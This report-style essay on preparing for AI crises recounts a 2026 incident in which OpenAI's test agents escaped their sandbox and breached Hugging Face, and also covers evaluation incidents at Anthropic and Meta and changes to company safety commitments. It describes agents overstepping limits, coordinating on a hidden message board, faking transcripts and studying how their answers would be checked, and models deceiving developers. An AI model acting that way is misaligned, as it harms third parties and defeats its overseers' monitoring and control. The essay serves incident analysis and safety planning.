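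The absence of an enemy also made early action harder to justify to voters. Voters will often pay for protection against an enemy, but in 2008 they had to pay firms that many of them blamed for the crisis. Before the first House vote, members of Congress told Kashkari that calls from constituents were running 99 to 1 against the rescue. The Dow Jones share index fell 777 points on the afternoon of the vote, and the calls then became more evenly split.

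Their anger outlasted the crisis. Congress later took away the Fed's power to lend to individual failing firms, and the Treasury's power to use its emergency fund to guarantee money market funds. Congress had a sensible reason, since bankers who expect a rescue take more risks. But officials who want those powers back in the next panic will have to ask Congress for them in public, while depositors and investors are deciding whether to withdraw their money.

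## An AI incident with no known attacker: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face shut out the intruder, disclosed the breach and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI worked out that its own models had done it. When queues formed outside Northern Rock in 2007, British officials could see that it was a bank run, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face recognized what kind of event it was dealing with while it was happening.

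The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies to customers so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Many copies of the models, known as agents, each worked on a separate task. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they escaped the test environment. An experimental research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, did some of it.

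### What happened and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which appeared while the attacker was still unknown.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
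| July 4–5 | Agents overload a shared internal service, and responders find that they have taken control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
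| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert at OpenAI, whose staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The two companies find that they are investigating the same agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for its internal messaging. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

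Early accounts left it unclear who had caught the agents. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on Hugging Face's systems. Both statements are accurate but concern different events. Only Hugging Face detected the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered OpenAI's alert on July 19, six days after that break-in had ended.

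The two investigations connected almost by accident on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail. Also on July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack by an autonomous agent with no known owner.

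Accounts also differ on when the incident began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives July 9. In OpenAI's event log, agents were on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and other agents had reached it in May.

### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI had three good chances to stop the incident. Each time, somebody noticed something, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

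In late May, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, but both were left alone. On June 11, according to Willison, OpenAI began training a highly persistent research model that could use the service hosting the message board and benefit from what earlier models had written there. Training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking rules, which made later agents more likely to break them. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents in July more likely to think of an unofficial message board.

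On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using a shared service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they presumably thought the alert came from normal test activity.

By July 5, the agents had administrator-level control of the shared service. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerability and reported it to JFrog, the software's developer. They also wiped the message board, but the leaders in charge did not know that it existed or what it meant. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

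Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI broadly agrees, though its wording varies. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could".

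### What worked and what people improvised

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the combination of signals the model flagged exposed the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. These standard responses to a break-in worked even though nobody at the company knew who the attacker was.

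The investigation went less smoothly. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials stayed within the company. Hugging Face had not foreseen the problem and was lucky to have the hardware to run the model.

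The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, probably because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend.

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July, but its August accounts don't describe how anyone used the plan during the incident. They describe a response involving teams from across the company, executives, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. The company's monitoring tools had also worked, raising alerts in June and twice in July.

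Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on July 19 and had fully blocked new runs by the next day. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model and its close relatives, but another copy turned up on July 29. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, so it evidently had no single way to stop them all in July.

OpenAI also invited in outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from the research group Redwood Research. (Cotra defined the start of the critical period for 80,000 Hours.) They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.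 The material was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

Under OpenAI's new rules, software monitors the written reasoning of models during training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The most important reform is that those staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on June 27 the same doubt had allowed the run to continue.

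OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its incident response plan. The protocol will specify which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams must be involved, and who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI's earlier planning had therefore not produced agreement on who makes these decisions, even within a single company with a chief executive.

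The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company moved staff to security and alignment in the meantime, at what it called significant cost.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because staff had improved the monitors using what the investigation found, then checked them against the same incident. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's responders had received alerts before.

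The monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake parts of their own transcripts because they wrongly expected a grader to read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small in scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a company that plans to rely on these logs in an emergency ought to establish whether they do.

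### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organizations. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic could reach had noticed anything before it contacted them.

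The cause differed from that of the OpenAI incident. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the test environment, had left the connection open. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise, at least at first. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

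Meta followed on August 5. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that it involved a sandbox escape. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the model had "conducted an autonomous attack". The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can attack a real company without escaping a sandbox.

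After Anthropic's announcement, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's disclosure brought the total to three, but Meta and Anthropic shared a contractor and a fault, so their cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two. However, Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months and came to light only because somebody searched, so companies that haven't searched can't say much about how often such incidents happen.

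### The four differences in this case

Unlike the National Defense Executive Reserve, OpenAI had full-time responders, and they were working on Sunday, July 5, and Sunday, July 19. But they were trained in security, and the people who could have recognized the significance of supposedly isolated agents writing to each other worked elsewhere in the company. A planning staff might have connected the two groups beforehand, for instance by asking what a responder should do if the intruder turned out to be one of the agents being tested. OpenAI now accepts that such cases need specialists in alignment and model training as well as security.

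Although the incident may seem unprecedented, OpenAI's responders had existing doctrine to draw on, and on July 5 and 6 they did more or less what a good security manual recommends. Such manuals assume that the attacker is an outsider who can be removed by cutting off access. Here the intruders were the agents OpenAI was testing, so it restarted them when it repaired the service and resumed its tests. The agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt service going online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue. This looks like a milder version of the nuclear planners' problem, because the security rules had been tested, but against a different kind of opponent.

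Each company had a single chain of command, but nobody had authority over both. OpenAI's executives could have stopped the tests at any time if they had known what their staff knew. Hugging Face could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything, and until July 20 it did not know that OpenAI was the company to ask. Once they were in touch, they cooperated well without a commander, as the boat crews did in New York. They already had a commercial relationship, neither gained from delay, and one of them could shut down the agents. Rivals disputing whose model had caused the damage would probably cooperate less well.

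Not knowing who the attacker was did surprisingly little harm at Hugging Face. Its staff could still evict the intruder, replace the stolen credentials and warn users, but they could not stop the attack at its source. Over the following days, the agents worked their way into OpenAI's own systems instead, and they obtained administrator access to a research cluster before OpenAI shut the tests down.

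### Whether such incidents are producing doctrine

Some lessons from the July incident quickly became written guidance. Four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) used the company's trouble with commercial models as the basis for a practical guide to running one's own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed, followed a week later. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and urged other laboratories to do the same. If OpenAI's staff learn and follow the 30-minute rule, it is already doctrine in the full sense.

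AI companies can also rerun parts of an incident, which generals can't do with a battle. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. According to The Decoder, METR's proposals for further investigation include searching the training data for earlier instances of the behavior, and retraining models without parts of that data to see what difference it makes.

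But these lessons may not remain useful. OpenAI has since locked away the research model, and findings from experiments on it may not apply to its successors, which will have had different training. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one. One of the METR investigators goes further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in July wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, and their activity crashed a server. A more capable system trying to avoid notice would presumably do neither, and would leave much less evidence to study.

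Lessons from an incident also have to reach people outside the company involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis ran to 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own. But OpenAI set the scope of the outside analysis, which excluded the company's handling of the incident and its planned reforms, and could remove any information that wasn't public. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They said they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

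A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and demanded the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, by law if necessary. The complaint is fair, because although the outsiders learned a great deal about what the agents did, the public has only OpenAI's account of why competent people saw the signs and let the tests go on, which is the question most useful to planners at other companies.

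### Whether an AI crisis would have an enemy

This report has so far treated an AI crisis as one without a known enemy. The events of July 2026 make that premise seem less secure, because people who agree on nearly all the facts disagree about whether an enemy was involved.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that calling the incident anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. It grants that OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails, that the test environment may have been badly built, and that models have cheated on tests for years. The agents' own reasoning gives this view some support. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but justified it by the goal. Another stopped over the same worry, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. However, none of the agents seems to have wanted to hurt anyone.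 Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

If the opponent is a misaligned AI, planners need monitoring that still works when the model is trying to defeat it, and they can't assume that the AI helping with the response is on their side. An AI system could also study a published emergency plan to find ways around it. In July, some agents found the published paper and code for ExploitGym and used them to work out how their answers would be checked. They then spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Keeping parts of the plan secret would help, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes, as it did at the British and American treasuries in 2008.

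Hugging Face at first imagined a human attacker who had either tricked a commercial model into helping or downloaded one without restrictions. OpenAI expects that criminals and others will soon run groups of agents like these on purpose. Deliberate human misuse is the most familiar possibility and the easiest to plan for. Police and the threat of punishment are some use against people, and defenders mostly need to be as well equipped as the attackers, which means arranging access to AI in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users only after the attack, too late to help with the first and most urgent analysis.

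A rival state would most resemble the enemies the Army plans for, since it would have laboratories and chips to study. Planners would want to guard the files that contain a model's trained abilities, keep their own progress secret, and avoid falling behind. Much of this is the opposite of what a misaligned AI calls for, which is to share warnings widely and slow down when in doubt. No state was involved in July, but it took a week to trace agents that weren't trying very hard to hide. A government whose power grid was under a similar attack might blame its main rival well before a week had passed. In the Proud Prophet war game, neither side believed the other's hotline messages, so a plan for this case should include evidence that a hostile government could check for itself.

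Anthropic's account of its own incidents best states the view that harm does not require an opponent. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The remedies are therefore to check the connections before a test, tell the model what is out of bounds, and read the logs. Anthropic has an obvious interest in attributing the incidents to operations rather than to its models, and Opus 4.7's four runs fit that conclusion poorly, as the company partly concedes. But closing the open connection would have prevented all three break-ins, whatever the models were like.

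Part of OpenAI's case also fits this view. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Like depositors in a bank run, the agents did damage while each was pursuing an ordinary goal, in their case a passing score. Removing the impossible tasks might have reduced this behavior, much as the guarantee calmed Northern Rock's customers.

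The comparison fails in a way that matters to planners. After OpenAI closed off one route, the agents found another, which an open connection would not do. Whether a danger adapts to the response may be a more useful question for planners than whether it counts as an enemy, because an adaptive danger needs watching after the repair, unlike a fixed fault that needs repairing only once. OpenAI's responders treated the July 5 compromise as a fault.

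Planners who can't tell which kind of danger they face should avoid ruling one out too early. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it asked, as a customer, whether an unknown attacker had accessed its data. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym, and its agents were still uncontained in its own network. A plan that listed the company's own models as possible sources of the attack might have led someone to check the test logs that afternoon.

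## AI companies' safety commitments and how they changed

By July 2026, some AI companies had spent almost three years writing down what they would do if their models became dangerous. Many of these plans rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific safety measure if an AI system reaches a specific capability. Models have since come close to some of these capabilities, and the companies have had to act. This makes the promises easier to check than the first nuclear war plan, which nobody could compare with a nuclear war.

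### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment needs a threshold, a way to test for it, a safeguard and someone to decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

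Anthropic has carried out one such commitment in full. It required Anthropic to apply a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model reached a certain threshold, roughly the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic found it harder than expected to test its models for biological risk. The models eventually passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a model may answer questions about a virus correctly without being much help to anyone trying to grow one, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

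Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, for models that might have crossed the threshold. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The package also includes access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic says that the commitment pushed it to build better classifiers and that the package proved affordable. Anthropic did what it had promised, but this is the company's own account of the results, and it might have built some of the same protections anyway.

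OpenAI reached a similar point in August 2026 with an upcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were Critical. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules.

Both companies treated a model as over the threshold when they could not rule out that it was. That is the safer choice, but it changes what the threshold is for. If no available test can show that a capable model is below the threshold, every later model will count as above it, and outsiders will learn very little when a model crosses it.

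### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise about biological weapons was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic defined the safeguards for the next level or two in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, to fill in later.

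Anthropic hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would adopt similar policies. It also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It thought that some of the later safeguards would be too hard for one company alone, but that by then others would see the danger and help.

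The first version of Anthropic's RSP had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the exception grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could invoke it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Armies revise their doctrine after experience in much the same way, but each of these changes also left outsiders with less to check.

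Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, so crossing one gave others only a weak reason to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued more generally that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

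Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits to the ASL-3 protections regardless of rivals, but it lists security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves as a recommendation for the industry and does not promise to achieve it alone. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes any delay depend on what competitors do. The appendix covers "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

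| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
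| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | Nothing about delay |

Anthropic's appendix omits the case in the last row, which may be the most likely one if Cotra is right that the leading companies will enter the AI critical period nearly level with each other. Just one careless company among them would release Anthropic from any promise to slow down.

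Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, hacking by AI models was the industry's most urgent safety problem. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

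### What critics said about the change

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new version at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because no company gives up revenue just to make a point. A report in which the company says the risk is too high and then justifies a release will cause less alarm. They worried that companies that had modeled their policies on Anthropic's would weaken them too. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress.

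Some people also felt misled. The exception had always been in a footnote, but many readers took the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Williams and Freund came to a more favorable view by comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to understate the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

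They may be right about that, but Anthropic could also have promised to pause for three months and publish its reasons. A pause "until the risk is acceptable" could last for years, while a three-month pause would have set the company back by a known amount and still served as a warning. Williams and Freund list other unconditional promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. The collective action problem explains why the company would not make an unlimited promise alone, but it does not explain why the company made so few limited ones.

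### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI showed that a company in a close race can accept a short delay. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) traces the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing.

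Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the work it was authorized to do, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But the harm was limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

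This is good evidence that OpenAI had a standard and held to it under pressure. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because the levels in OpenAI's published framework are defined by what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before anyone in the company used it, but a rival or a regulator could not have predicted from the High and Critical levels that this model would fail.

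The standard may also have been lower than it sounds. If OpenAI judges each model mainly by whether it behaves worse than the last, a model that behaves badly can still pass if the previous one was just as bad. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, the model had invented fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into their projects. It attacked without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

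Jackson praised the decision but argued that governments should decide which models are safe enough, because companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models and OpenAI's competitors may not be as careful. Whether governments have the powers to enforce such a threshold is a separate question. His point about competitors had already had a small test in August, when OpenAI paused some work on its models and Anthropic did not slow down in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the pause came days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on.

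OpenAI's framework also said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If several companies have such clauses, one release without those safeguards could lead each of them to loosen its standards in turn.

### What the commitments left behind

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, but the company still uses much of what it built around that promise. It still runs the classifiers, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of the policy. Staff can report violations anonymously, including to someone who does not answer to that officer, and the board receives a summary of the reports every quarter.

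Anthropic has also settled who makes decisions about risk, at least inside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk assessments. If they argue that a risk is tolerable because other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and an outside trust must approve too. OpenAI's staff would have benefited from similarly clear rules in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and release, along with a procedure for incidents.

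Eleven more companies adopted policies similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies when they required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's document was therefore still useful to others after the company decided it could not keep every commitment in it.

The National Defense Executive Reserve still had its paperwork after its practical experience was gone. Anthropic kept up the practice after the promise ended, which is much closer to what Eisenhower described. The difference is probably that Anthropic pays people to do this work every day.

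How well the companies understand the problem is harder to judge. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to explain how its models could cause a catastrophe, what protects against it and why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic says that writing a forerunner of these reports in May 2025 helped it understand the risks, which is the benefit Eisenhower claimed for planning. But Anthropic also accepts in the policy that the argument that a model will not commit serious sabotage may at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. That argument stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic warns that they may also become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

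METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The reporting is therefore good enough for outsiders to find faults, an opportunity that the nuclear planners' critics usually lacked. But reassurances based on the models' limits will no longer hold as the models improve, and Anthropic may not have the tests to detect when that happens.

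### Using AI to make later AI safe

Cotra pointed out in the interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share a plan for when their own researchers can no longer keep up. As AI systems improve, the companies plan to use them for more and more of the work of making the next systems safe. She granted that it sounds crazy to expect the source of a problem to solve it, but she thought the principle was sound. She compared it to cars, which made new crimes possible but which the police could also use.

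If the plan failed, Cotra expected the reason to be that companies had moved too little AI labor to safety work, which she thought more likely than alignment proving too hard. The companies had made no numerical promise about how much they would move. Under pressure from competitors, a company with AI systems equal to 100,000 very able people might assign only 100 of them to safety. That could be more than it had before and still be far too little to keep up with the speed of everything else.

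Cotra proposes starting early, because a large company rarely changes direction overnight. Each company would gradually raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety, and publish that figure along with the share of its staff working on safety. This would be an if-then commitment with a number in it. Rob Wiblin suggested that the companies might sign a contract to devote half their computing power to safety. Cotra replied that it would probably run into antitrust law, and a statute would have to define which research counts as safety.

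Cotra also thinks of a pause as a matter of degree, ranging from no intervention, where nearly all AI labor would go into making better AI, to a complete stop, where none would. A company or government that slowed down would still need something for its AI systems to do. Deciding in advance what that should be is ordinary planning, and it would be useful however long the pause lasted.

Some preparation can't wait for AI help. Cotra's example was stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. These take a long time to build, and AI systems may still be little help in making them by the time those systems are good at designing weapons. More generally, she thinks people should specialize now in whatever AI is likely to be worst at later.

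MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, make a related argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They accept that people can leave many problems to future AI systems, but argue that some problems will arrive before AI can help and that some opportunities will close. For example, rivals may agree to share power or resources while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but refuse once one of them knows, and later AI, however intelligent, could not restore that uncertainty.

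Organizations outside the companies have preparations of their own to make. The grantmaker where Cotra worked spent more than 80% of its grant money on salaries, and in a critical period it might want to spend most of it on AI labor instead. She pointed out several obstacles:

- The leading company might stop selling access to its best models, or the price might soar. A funder could protect itself by owning chips, or shares in companies that make them.
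- A junior employee usually proposed a grant, and two to four layers of managers approved it. Nobody would want to decide on a billion dollars that way, and there was no other procedure.
- Leaders might hesitate for fear of spending everything on a false alarm.

The second obstacle is the easiest to remove, because an organization can decide who may approve a very large grant, and what evidence they need, without predicting anything about AI.

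### Whether AI could be the planning staff

If AI systems can do safety research, they might also do the staff work that preparation for an AI crisis lacks. They would be available full time and could read far more than any office of fifty people. But in October 2025 Cotra found them much less helpful in her own work, such as deciding on grants, than her friends did in machine-learning research, and a staff officer's job is more like hers.

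Models have improved since then, but mistakes in this kind of work are harder to catch. Cotra thought that people could set up software or manufacturing so that an AI system's worst mistakes would be noticed, but that humans might still need to check grantmaking. The outside investigators of the July incident had AI agents do much of their reading and found them often unreliable.

Cotra gave a reason to expect some of the weakness to persist. AI systems learn fastest on tasks where success is quickly clear, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't. A person can read a policy paper and approve of it within an hour, so developers can train a model to write papers that people like. Running a large team for a year gives far less feedback. We should therefore expect AI to become good at writing plans well before it is good at carrying them out.

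If Eisenhower was right that plans are worthless but planning is everything, officials who ask a model for a crisis plan and file the result learn almost nothing. They would learn more by drafting plans themselves and having the model invent scenarios, play the opponent and criticize their drafts.

One reply is that the AI system would have done the learning and could still be there when the crisis came. An AI staff would not retire or change jobs, which would have solved the executive reserve's worst problem. But companies replace their models every few months, so records and a briefing method would have to pass the experience on to each new model. Officials would also depend on the system in the one kind of emergency where they might have to switch it off.

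### Whether a promise can replace a commander

An army can keep its plan secret because it carries the plan out through orders. AI companies don't take orders from each other, but they can still coordinate if each knows what the others will do, which they can learn from published commitments. This is the best argument for writing plans down even if they will need changing. In this respect, an if-then commitment is more like a treaty to defend an ally than like a war plan. Governments publish such treaties so that other countries know what they will do.

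A promise to slow down can change a rival's decision if the rival believes it. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The outcome is worth 3 to each if both slow down and 1 to each if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect an average of 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. It should slow down if 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is above one half. A believable promise that raises p from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore changes the company's decision from racing to slowing down.

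Now suppose racing alone is worth 4, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from being careful. Trust no longer helps, and the companies need penalties, or an agreement under which neither can race without the other finding out and doing the same. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in the first situation, where trust helps. Nobody knows which situation the companies are in, and it could change as the stakes rise.

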